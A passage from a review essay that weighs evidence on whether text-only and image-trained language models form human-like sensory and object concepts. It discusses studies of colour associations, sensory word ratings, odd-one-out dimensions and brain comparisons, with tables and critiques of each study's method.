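Nadler and colleagues conclude that such experience may play an important part in reasoning about colour. The differences between people and GPT-3.5 are real, but their cause is less clear. At least 60% of people chose something other than the most popular colour for a given word, so an unusual answer isn't necessarily unlike a human one. Asking one model 100 times is also more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying many people, which may explain some of GPT-3.5's consistency. Its failures on opposites could come from weak reasoning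 in an older model, since people's choice of pink may come more from culture than from vision.

The explanations are also poor evidence of where an association came from. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its number for instruction manuals, it referred to manuals it had "seen".

By contrast, in the more recent *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts, some of them abstract, correlated strongly with people's. They treat GPT-4 as a multimodal model, but it differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, so its improvement over GPT-3.5 can't be credited to visual grounding.

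### How far the analogy holds

Blind people's agreement with sighted people about the shape and texture of animals is weak evidence that text alone would be enough for a model, because blind people also have a lifetime of touching, hearing and moving among things. A blind person who reads that an animal is round and smooth can draw on having felt round, smooth things, which a text-only model has never done. In Harnad's terms, blind people already have a large grounded vocabulary from which to build the rest. Barratt writes that they develop their understanding of colour through language alone, but that language also builds on their other experience.

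Colour is a better test because nobody can touch or hear it, but blind people still have relevant experience. Many congenitally blind people, like the sighted, associate red with hot and blue with cold. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) starts from this finding and examines how such associations can be learned from language, but knowing what heat feels like may help too. In an interview with AIhub (2026), Guilbeault similarly argues that it is too simple to regard colour-blind people as learning colour purely from word statistics, because they have emotions and a rich experience of sound, and even those who see no colours see shades of grey. This experience may be why colour-blind people's associations were closer to those of colour-seeing people than to GPT-3.5's.

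What blind people don't know is also an unreliable guide to what a large language model can't learn from text. A model trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, and it can store facts that a person would never come across or would soon forget. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as that of axolotls, whereas half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow. Some smaller models make a different kind of mistake, giving green as the colour of bananas. Hauptman and colleagues attribute this to writers naming a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

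## Ratings of words on sensory and non-sensory scales

Studies of blind people have mostly concerned colour and a few other visual properties. Word ratings cover thousands of concepts and every sense, so they can show more precisely where a model differs from people. Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of four models from 2022 and 2023, two trained only on text (GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2) and two also trained on images (GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). They used seven scales from the Glasgow Norms (all but familiarity and age of acquisition) and all 11 sensory and motor scales from the Lancaster norms. They call the Glasgow scales "non-sensorimotor" because none concerns a particular sense or body part. For the Lancaster scales, they used the 4,442 words in both collections.

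The models received nearly the same instructions as people. But when asked how strongly it experienced a word through the senses, ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The models were therefore reporting on people's experience, which someone with no sense of smell could also do to some extent for smells.

### Emotion, the senses and movement

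The models' ratings of emotion matched people's closely. On valence, the correlation with people's average ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. For actions of the foot and leg, it was only 0.38 and 0.58, according to an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no reliable evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

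| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-only) | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 (with images) | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| PaLM (text-only) | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini (with images) | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

A lack of evidence for a gap doesn't prove that there is none, especially on the sensory scales, where the researchers had only 105 pairs of people to compare, against 22,730 on the Glasgow scales. But small samples make real gaps easier to miss, which would tend to inflate the sensory and motor counts, so sample size can't explain why those counts are so low.

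GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. Gemini was also trained on images, but it did no better on these scales than the text-only models. Images may have improved GPT-4's ratings, but they were not enough to bring Gemini to the same level.

RSA, which compares whole sets of scales, gave slightly different results. For the two OpenAI models together, similarity to people was about 0.21 lower in the motor domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but only about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both the motor and sensory domains.

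### Did images produce the gains?

Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images had improved the models, the improvement should be largest on scales related to vision. For each scale, they calculated how strongly people's ratings correlate with their ratings for sight. The correlation is 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.01 for taste. They then measured how much closer the model with images was to people than the text-only model from the same company:

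gain = arctanh(r with images) − arctanh(r text-only)

Gains are differences in arctanh(r), where r is a model's correlation with people's average ratings. The arctanh function (Fisher's transformation) stretches the scale near 1, where further improvement is harder. According to the 2023 version, the correlation for imageability rose from 0.26 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, a gain of 1.26 on the transformed scale. The gain for the foot and leg scale was 0.26.

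Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict a scale's gain from its correlation with sight. This correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. They describe the analysis as a pilot and acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of visual training, but they call visual inputs a major factor in GPT-4's improvement.

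That conclusion is stronger than the regression can support. The R² of 0.70 concerns only why some scales improved more than others. It doesn't mean that images produced 70% of the improvement, since anything that helped every scale equally would not affect it. The models in each pair also differ in size, training text and tuning, and these differences could have helped some scales more than others.

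In the 2023 version, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other scales in place of sight, and the pattern became weaker as those scales became less related to vision. So the gains were concentrated on vision-related scales. But people also tend to rate things they can see as more concrete and imageable, so a model that learned from text to separate concrete words from abstract ones more consistently would improve on all these scales at once. Xu and colleagues controlled for concreteness when they tested whether models do worse on sensory scales, but the regression for the gains has correlation with sight as its only predictor.

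Ratings of sight don't fit the visual explanation especially well. Their correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76, a gain of 0.72, much smaller than the gain for imageability. The individual-level results show a similar problem for Gemini. In the table below, d is the gap between people's agreement with one another and their agreement with the model, divided by the typical spread of these correlations. It is positive when people agreed with one another more than with the model.

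| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

Gemini's ratings were far closer to people's than PaLM's were on concreteness and imageability, but only slightly closer on sight. If images were responsible for the improvement, we would expect it to be larger on sight.

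### The puzzle of taste

The visual explanation fits taste less well, because taste is almost unrelated to sight and yet GPT-4 nearly closed the gap that GPT-3.5 had left, with d falling from 2.79 to 0.05. That is the largest fall on any of the 18 scales. On the other 17, d tended to fall more where a scale was more closely related to vision. Taste is an exception to that pattern, but it shows that something other than images can produce a very large gain.

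However, the regression used average ratings, and taste looks different in those. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's models to rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words on the six senses. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, and the last column gives the correlation between the averages of two random groups of ten people.

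| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

For taste, GPT-4 improved only from 0.39 to 0.47, much less than for sight, as the regression would predict. Agreement between groups of people is also 0.47.

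The two results may differ because most words have nothing to do with taste. People's average taste rating was just 0.38 out of 5. Two people will probably both give zero to nearly all of these words, so they agree well. Averaging over many people turns the zeros into slightly different small numbers, and a rank correlation then depends heavily on differences that mean very little. GPT-3.5's average rating was 1.56, which suggests that it gave taste ratings above zero to words that people rated zero. GPT-4's average was 0.34. A model that learned to rate such words zero would agree much more closely with individual people, but its correlation with the average ratings would barely change.

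GPT-3.5 seems to have made the same kind of mistake with touch. Its touch ratings averaged 3.97, compared with 1.21 for people, and touch was the strongest sense for 41% of words, against 2.5% in the human ratings. The model was trained on so much text that it probably had some information about which things people can touch but used the scale badly. If so, some of GPT-4's apparent progress in sensory knowledge came from interpreting the question better.

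### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues tested whether images were the main reason for better visual ratings by comparing GPT-4, which they describe as trained on text and images, with GPT-4o, which also handles audio and video. GPT-4o's correlation with people was far lower for sight (0.44, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4) and somewhat lower for touch. It was higher for sensations inside the body and about the same for taste and smell. If images were the main reason, the model with more visual training should have done at least as well on sight as its predecessor.

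The researchers also compared the models' profile of ratings for each word across all six senses with people's. They counted a model's profile as accurate if it differed from people's by no more than groups of people could plausibly differ from each other by chance. By this standard, GPT-4 was accurate on 83% of words and GPT-4o on 74%.

This does not show that visual training makes a model less human-like. Both models had visual training, so neither was text-only, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how they differ in size. Lee and colleagues infer from GPT-4o's price that it is unlikely to be much larger than GPT-4. But it could be much smaller, since it cost $2.50 per million input tokens in December 2024 and GPT-4 cost $30. If so, its smaller size could have made it less human-like and hidden a benefit from images.

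The comparison is evidence against using the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results to measure visual learning. The same kind of rating improved sharply between one pair of OpenAI's models and worsened between another, although visual capabilities increased both times. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that accepts images, scored 0.33 for sight, slightly below the 0.36 of text-only GPT-3.5. A matched pair would be a much better test because both models start from the same language model.

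### Size can improve sensory ratings too

More recent models show how much sensory ratings can improve without images. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, five of them sensory: colour, visual form, touch, hearing, and taste and smell combined. For each word, the models rated their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The table gives the average correlation between the models' and people's ratings on the five sensory dimensions, for a smaller and a larger model in each of four families.

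| Family | Accepts images | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No | −0.16 (8 billion parameters) | 0.73 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3 | No | 0.32 (4 billion) | 0.81 (8 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | −0.09 (4 billion) | 0.70 (27 billion) |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0.19 (4 billion) | 0.64 (30 billion) |

Within the Llama family, text-only models went from slightly worse than chance to fairly close agreement with people's ratings. This improvement is as large as any between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it happened without images. Some of it may come from larger models using the rating scale better rather than from changes in their concepts, but the same is true of GPT-4's improvement.

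At 8 billion parameters, text-only Qwen3 scored 0.81, while its vision-language counterpart, Qwen3-VL, scored 0.30. The study was not designed to test the effect of images, and the two models probably differ in their later tuning, so images may not have caused the lower score. Still, the result shows that a text-only model of modest size can give good sensory ratings.

The main study contains another hint of this. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, performed comparably to GPT-4 on their scales. DeepSeek-V3 is generally regarded as a text-only model. If so, a model can reach GPT-4's level of agreement without images, even if images helped GPT-4 reach it.

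The best models now do very well on ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with people across all 14 dimensions, at 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as about 0.89 in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure fits better with their ceilings for the separate dimensions, which range from 0.62 to 0.91. If it is correct, Claude is almost at the ceiling.

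Movement is still an exception. The study had only one motor dimension, self-motion, and larger models were not reliably better at it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but 0.12 on self-motion, while Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model overall, scored 0.69. A single dimension is weak evidence, but this result agrees with the low motor scores in the older models.

### When nobody names the scale

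A rating question names the property to be rated. A model asked how strongly people experience coffee through smell doesn't have to come up with smell on its own. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever properties came to mind.

The first experiment used 293 abstract nouns. Each model gave four properties per word, and another model sorted these into four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state and "sun" is a verbal association. The researchers repeated this ten times and calculated how often each category came up for each word. They correlated these frequencies with those from people's answers, separately for each category. A high correlation for the sensorimotor category would mean that the model tends to give more sensorimotor properties for the same words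 as people do.

No model had an average correlation above about 0.37, while the researchers estimated the human ceiling at 0.97. Models produced more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. They gave about as many sensorimotor properties as people overall, but often for different words. They also agreed much more with one another than with people.

Neither size nor images made a consistent difference. The two best models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, were text-only. GPT-5.4 (0.30) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.26) scored lower, although both accept images and are far more capable. GPT-OSS did worse with 120 billion parameters (0.20) than with 20 billion (0.30).

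These words were abstract, and even supporters of visual grounding might not expect images to help much with them. The second experiment, which asked for five clues to each word's meaning, included 119 concrete words as well as 236 abstract ones. The best correlation was 0.36 for abstract words and 0.53 for concrete ones. The human ceiling for concrete words was also above 0.9, so the models fell well short there too, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to abstract concepts. Models that accept images had the four highest scores on concrete words, but the text-only Llama 3.1 70B came fifth, at 0.47. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which accepts images, both scored 0.42.

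### How large is the gap really?

Translation may explain some of the gap in the first experiment, because people answered in German while the models received English translations, which may have different associations. It can't explain all of the gap, since the second experiment gave similar results without translated words.

Sorting the answers into categories is another possible source of error. Two human coders had chosen the same category for only 77% of answers in the first experiment and 64% in the second. Such disagreements affect comparisons between people and models but have little effect on the ceiling, which compares groups of people whose answers went through the same coding. When Chlapanis and colleagues sorted some models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, so the coding model is unlikely to be the source of error. But their coders could have applied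 the categories differently from the original coders.

As in the study of colour associations, repeated runs of one model are also no substitute for many different people. Running Gemma 3 4B 100 times instead of ten raised the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.32. These problems probably make the gap look larger than it is, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.37 and 0.97.

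### What ratings reveal and hide

The two tasks suggest that a model can correctly attribute a property to a concept without giving that property the importance people do. Similarly, the blind people who knew that bananas are yellow gave colour little weight when judging similarity. A concept space built from ratings can hide this difference, because the researcher has already decided which properties count and asked about each one.

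It is also hard to tell from ratings how a model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues looked at the words on which both GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed most from people. When the models' rating for a particular sense was far from people's, it was usually too high (154 of 204 cases), most often for smell. People rated "vineyard" as mainly visual, but the models also rated it as having a strong smell and some taste. When asked why, a model mentioned grapes and wine. Such explanations are unreliable, but we would expect this error if the model relied on associated words. The models also connected "nostril" strongly with smell, although people don't usually perceive a nostril by smelling it.

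A model that relied entirely on which words occur near each other would rate most words correctly. "Coffee" often occurs near "aroma", so the model would rate coffee high for smell, even without any information about the smell itself.

Poor ratings, conversely, can understate the sensory information a model has. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features. Gemma 3 4B's sensory ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with people's, but one of its internal features, which responded mainly to words for food, had a correlation of 0.58. The researchers selected features from a large pool for how well they matched the human ratings, so some of that correlation may be luck. Even so, the model seems to have had sensory information that its ratings didn't reflect. Fine-tuning on human ratings might bring out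 such information, but it could also teach the model new facts about the ratings.

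## Object dimensions recovered from odd-one-out choices

Unlike a rating question, the odd-one-out task doesn't specify a property to judge, so a model's choices also depend on how much weight it gives each property. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two commercial models and recovered 66 dimensions from each model's choices. They then compared these with the 66 dimensions Hebart and colleagues had recovered from people's choices. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025.

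### Definitions for one model, photographs for the other

The two models were GPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model. Each judged the same 4.7 million triplets of THINGS objects that people had judged. For each triplet, Gemini saw three photographs, as people had, while GPT-3.5 got each object's name and a short definition from WordNet (a database of word meanings), Google or Wikipedia.

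Du and colleagues then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices, starting from 100 dimensions. Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions for both models and for people. The researchers kept 66 for each model to match the human number, so the equal number of dimensions is not a finding.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dimensions in predicting the same group's choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
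| Ceiling for that accuracy | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Progress from guessing to the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy in sorting objects into 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The first row shows how well Gemini's dimensions predict Gemini's own choices, not how often Gemini agrees with people. Du and colleagues report that the accuracy for Gemini is 85.9% of its ceiling, but that figure includes the accuracy expected from guessing. When accuracy is measured from the guessing rate of 33.3%, as in the third row, the dimensions describe both models less completely than they describe people.

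GPT-3.5's dimensions sorted objects into categories better than Gemini's, perhaps because Gemini grouped some objects by how they looked in the photographs. The last row shows how many dimensions per object are needed to keep 95% to 99% of the predictive performance. People seem to use more properties of each object than either model. Du and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's low number to its lack of visual input, but Gemini was given the photographs and its range is hardly higher.

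### Agreement with people

For 48 of the objects, the researchers collected choices on every possible triplet and compared the resulting similarity table with the human one. They corrected the correlation for noise:

corrected r = r(model, people) / √(reliability of model × reliability of people)

Reliability here is the correlation between two tables, each made from half of the same group's choices. If the uncorrected correlation is 0.70 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.82.

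On this measure, both kinds of language model were closer to people than networks trained only on images. A news report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' page about *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) adds that the multimodal models were the more consistent with people. Du and colleagues chart the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but give exact correlations for two open-weight models. Qwen2-VL 7B, which saw the photographs, correlated with people at 0.70, and Llama 3.1 8B, which received names and definitions, at 0.51. The two models are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference, but they come from different companies and learned from different text.

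The researchers also inferred the choices Qwen2-VL's vision encoder would make on its own, by pairing the two photographs with the most similar vectors and treating the third as the odd one out. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used a similar shortcut to simulate 20 million choices by a vision network. The choices of Qwen2-VL's encoder had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's. The full model agreed with people more closely, which suggests that much of its agreement came from how it processed the images after encoding them, probably drawing in part on what it had learned from text.

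### How researchers match two dimensions

Du and colleagues matched model dimensions to human ones by correlating the dimensions' values across all 1,854 objects, and counted a correlation above 0.4 as strong. By this standard, 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human dimension. With a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions.

The thresholds are lenient. A correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.2 means it accounts for only 4%. The counts also don't measure how many human dimensions each model recovered, because several of a model's dimensions can match the same human one.

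For example, suppose people have a single "food" dimension that is 1 for 200 foods and 0 for 1,600 other objects. A model instead divides the same foods into separate dimensions for 40 fruits, 40 vegetables, 15 nuts and other groups. "Food" has a correlation of 0.43 with both "fruit" and "vegetable", but only 0.26 with "nut". "Fruit" and "vegetable" would both count as strong matches for "food", while "nut" would count as unmatched even though the model had classified every nut correctly.

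The models' dimensions did split in this way. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for vegetables, fruits, nuts, frozen treats and hot drinks, and for livestock and wild animals. Gemini divided the human "fluid-related" dimension into containers and fluids, but merged parts of "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one dimension for insects. An unmatched dimension may therefore only show that a model divides a category differently, so 42 matches against 31 is a rough measure of how much closer Gemini is to people.

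### Colour, texture and shape

The names that the researchers gave the dimensions show more clearly what is missing. The table lists the main ones for appearance, slightly shortened.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | white, red, black, sand-coloured, green, yellow, orange, colourful, brown (with wood) | none | colourful, green (with plants) |
| Texture and pattern | grainy, fluffy, coarse pattern, fine-grained pattern, grid-like | grainy, fluffy | grainy, soft, coarse pattern, fine-grained pattern |
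| Shape | round, long, tubular, spherical, elliptical, cylindrical, spiky, flat | elongated, flat, spiky, sharp | round, elongated, flat |

Du and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 lacks sensory dimensions such as colour or shape. Their labels for the model's dimensions support this for colour but not entirely for shape, since they include "rodlike/elongated", "thin/flat" and "spiny/spiky". GPT-3.5 may have got some of this shape information from the definitions, which can describe an object's form. Blind people's knowledge of animals showed the same difference between shape and colour.

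Gemini had more dimensions for pattern and arrangement, such as "stacked" and "many small things", but none for red, white or black, even though it was given the photographs. Ramidi and Scharp cite "fine-grained pattern" as an example of the perceptual features in the models' concept spaces. That dimension came from Gemini, and GPT-3.5's list has no close equivalent.

Other tests suggest that vision-language models make limited use of appearance. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models recognised materials in three-dimensional scenes nearly as well as people, but did much worse on simple two-dimensional textures and on abstract shapes that don't belong to a clear class. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, people and GPT-4o picked the odd one out among materials, a task where knowing an object's category presumably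 helps less. They agreed on 47% of triplets, compared with 33% by chance. How poor that is depends on how often people agree with one another about the same materials.

### How a dimension gets its name

To name each of the models' dimensions, ten of the study's authors looked at photographs of the 12 objects with the highest values on that dimension and suggested one or two words. The lead authors then chose the final label. For the human dimensions, they used existing names.

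Naming the dimensions involves judgement. A set of fruits could suggest "food", "round" or "colourful", and researchers familiar with the human dimensions might prefer a name already used for one of those. For GPT-3.5, the researchers were also looking at photographs the model had never received, so any similarity in colour or texture might be unrelated to why it grouped the objects.

Du and colleagues also used a newer version of Gemini to name the dimensions. Its names usually matched theirs for categories such as vegetables, weapons and musical instruments, but often differed for dimensions related to appearance. The table's first two columns refer to dimensions from Gemini Pro Vision.

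| Authors' name | Newer Gemini's name |
|---|---|
| fine-grained pattern | raw materials/natural resources |
| coarse pattern/many things | arts and crafts |
| grainy | natural materials/raw materials |
| round/curvature | obsolete technology |

The researchers attribute such differences to the newer model's difficulty with abstract naming, and they may be right. The correlations with human dimensions don't depend on the names, but the evidence that Gemini has more visual dimensions than GPT-3.5 partly does, and these are the names the two labellers disagreed on.

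### A method built for people

Zheng and colleagues designed SPoSE for human choices. It describes a model's choices in terms of shared properties whether or not the model uses such properties to choose. Du and colleagues ran the method on choices generated from random vectors to check whether it makes any data look meaningful. The resulting dimensions had no recognisable meaning, so the models' interpretable dimensions reflect real structure in their choices.

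The check doesn't show what a missing dimension means, because SPoSE's penalty tends to remove properties that affect few choices. If a model used colour only when category didn't determine the choice, "red" might disappear from its dimensions even though the model could identify which things were red.

Du and colleagues give an example that fits this possibility. In one triplet, people's choice depended mainly on "red", while GPT-3.5's depended on "protective". When they added an instruction to focus on redness or colour, GPT-3.5 made the same choice as people. It had the information about colour but hadn't used it, though one triplet can't show how often this happens.

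The recovered dimensions also depend on the text the model is given. Du and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, write a detailed description of each photograph, and gave Llama 3.1 these descriptions instead of the definitions. The dimensions recovered from Llama's activations then included one for colour and several for spatial arrangement, although Llama had never seen an image. So the colour dimension had been missing partly because the definitions didn't describe the photographs. But the correlation with people's similarities rose only from 0.49 to 0.53. Either the descriptions left out much of what people respond to, or it counted for too little in Llama's activations.

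### The fit to brain activity

The researchers also compared the dimensions with brain scans from four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They focused on areas that respond strongly to particular categories: the extrastriate body area (bodies), the fusiform face area (faces), and the parahippocampal place area and retrosplenial cortex (places). In these areas, similarities based on the human and Gemini dimensions fit the brain activity better than those based on GPT-3.5's dimensions or on CLIP.

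Across the whole brain, the models' dimensions performed closer to the human ones with regression than with RSA. With RSA in small patches of the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions performed about 60% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's about 85%. With a regression fitted to predict activity at each point, GPT-3.5's reached 90% and Gemini's nearly matched the human ones. A regression can give each dimension whatever weight best fits the brain data, while RSA uses the weights from the odd-one-out choices, so some of GPT-3.5's shortfall probably comes from how much weight it gives to different properties.

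The brain results are weak evidence about what a text-only model knows, because neither GPT-3.5 nor Gemini had judged the scenes in the scanner study. Du and colleagues instead trained a regression to predict each dimension's value for those scenes from CLIP's vectors for images and text. Because CLIP is a vision-language model, this step could have added visual information to GPT-3.5's dimensions. Gemini's dimensions went through the same step, so the comparison between the two models is fairer than the absolute scores. But comparisons with brain areas selective for bodies, faces and places mostly test knowledge of categories, which GPT-3.5 already captured well, and reveal little about whether its knowledge of colour is human-like.

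### Human-like structure from text alone

Text-only models can do well on odd-one-out choices when the comparison requires few dimensions. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3's choices yielded a three-dimensional space that accounted for 80% of the variation in distances recovered from people's choices. With so few dimensions, broad categories probably matter most. The study also concluded that a language model's conceptual structure varies more between tasks than people's does, so a space recovered from a single task may not describe the model's concepts in general.

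In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for text, arguing that models can acquire human-like concepts just by learning to predict it, without any grounding in the world. (This is a different team from Xu, Peng and colleagues, who compared word ratings.) Their main model was Llama 3 70B, a text-only model trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the base version, which had no instruction tuning.

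The researchers obtained the model's concepts with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model produces the word that matches a definition. Each prompt contained example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new definition and an arrow. The model produced the correct word for 79.5% of THINGS objects with one example and 89.5% with 24. The researchers used the model's activations at the last arrow, just before it produced the word, as its vector for the concept. Using a definition avoids the ambiguity of a bare word such as "bat".

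To check that the model wasn't just copying, they included the new definition among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The distances between concepts also became stable, and those from 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with those from 120.

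The vectors matched human judgements well on several tests:

- **Categories.** They sorted 962 objects into 23 categories with 90.6% accuracy.
- **Similarity of word pairs.** Their correlation with people's ratings was 0.78 on SimLex-999, a set of 999 pairs, compared with 0.46 for fastText.
- **Properties within a category.** The researchers placed the items of a category on a scale between two extremes, such as animals from small to large. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property.

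The model did much worse on the THINGS odd-one-out choices. It predicted 52.4% of people's choices, a little over halfway from guessing to the human ceiling of 67.7%. Older vectors that combine word2vec with WordNet predicted 49.7%, less than three percentage points below the model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on vastly more text. On the categories, the model beat the same vectors by more than five points.

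### Which of these tests need the senses?

Most of the successful tests, especially sorting into categories, require little sensory knowledge. Size is visible, but people also write a great deal about which animals are large. On the older set of 18 categories that Du and colleagues used, Llama's vectors scored 92.4%, compared with 87.1% for the 66 dimensions recovered from people's own choices. The comparison is uneven because Llama's vectors have far more dimensions. Still, sorting objects into categories better evidently doesn't make a concept space more human-like in other respects.

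Some odd-one-out choices do require sensory knowledge. To find where the model failed, Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed the human dimensions one at a time for each triplet and noted which removal most reduced the predicted probability of the human choice. For each dimension, they calculated how often the model was wrong on the triplets where that dimension mattered most. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colours: yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white. Texture and shape came next.

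A second analysis tested whether the information was present but underused. The researchers trained a regression to predict each human dimension from the model's vectors, because a regression could pick up colour even if colour had little effect on the model's overall similarities. The regression recovered categories and functions, such as animals, food and transport, much better than texture, shape or colour, and it did worst on colour. The vectors contained some information about every dimension, but giving that information more weight would probably not be enough to close the gap.

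Llama may still encode the information that seems to be missing. Its vectors came from just before it named an object from a definition, and it may not need to represent colour strongly to produce the word "strawberry". A question about colour could draw on information that this method misses. People had also seen particular photographs, whose colours may not have been typical of the objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that language may be an inefficient source of such information, or may not contain it at all.

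Their brain results show a similar division. They used scans of three people who had viewed 8,740 photographs of 720 THINGS objects, and averaged each person's responses across photographs of the same object. Llama's vectors predicted activity in many visual areas, including some in V1, an early area that processes simple features such as edges. But the dimensions from human choices explained additional activity in V1 and the neighbouring V2, whereas Llama's vectors added a modest amount, mostly in higher areas. Averaging across photographs also removes much of what is specific to each one, which favours a model that is given only the concept.

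### What Gemini's advantage supports

In both studies, colour was the hardest information to obtain from text. GPT-3.5 had no colour dimensions, and Llama 3 failed most often on choices that depended on colour. The studies used different models and methods, but both models worked from definitions, so the definitions could have caused both results.

The contrast between GPT-3.5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence that visual training makes concepts more human-like. The models differ in maker, training text and tuning, and perhaps in size. Most importantly, Gemini was given the same photographs as people during the test, so its 11 extra matching dimensions may come more from those photographs than from what it had learned about the concepts from images in training.

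Du and colleagues' experiment with image descriptions shows that a text-only model can gain a colour dimension from information about the photographs, without visual training. The reverse comparison, in which a vision-language model is given only the names and definitions, is missing. If that model still produced more of the human visual dimensions than a text-only model built from the same language model, the difference would be much harder to explain without visual training.

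## Comparisons across many models at once

Du and colleagues gave photographs to their vision-language model and definitions to their text-only one. Studdiford and colleagues avoided this difference in inputs by giving every model only words, whether or not it had been trained on images. Any advantage for the image-trained models would have to come from their training, not from pictures in the test. But the 77 models differ in many other ways, which the researchers had to correct for statistically.

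### From judgements to a score

The 128 THINGS objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car", vary in size and familiarity and include living and artificial things. The researchers used each model's roughly 35,000 answers to place every object in a 30-dimensional space, so that the object a model chose was, as far as possible, closer to the target than the one it rejected. They used 30 dimensions because that many account for over 95% of the variation in the human vectors for these objects. They estimated that a space of this size requires at least 26,900 judgements.

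Each model's score is the Procrustes R² between its space and the human one. Scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J 6B, a model from 2021, to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B. Both models are text-only.

### Separate and joint effects

The researchers first looked at how the scores varied with each ingredient separately. They then put all the ingredients into one regression, which estimates each one's effect while holding the others fixed.

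| Ingredient | On its own | With the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | t = 5.11 | β = 0.13 |
| Image training | t = 0.34 | β = −0.102 |
| Length of the vector passed between layers | r = 0.54 | β = 0.048 |
| Width of the network inside each layer | r = 0.40 | β = 0.049 |
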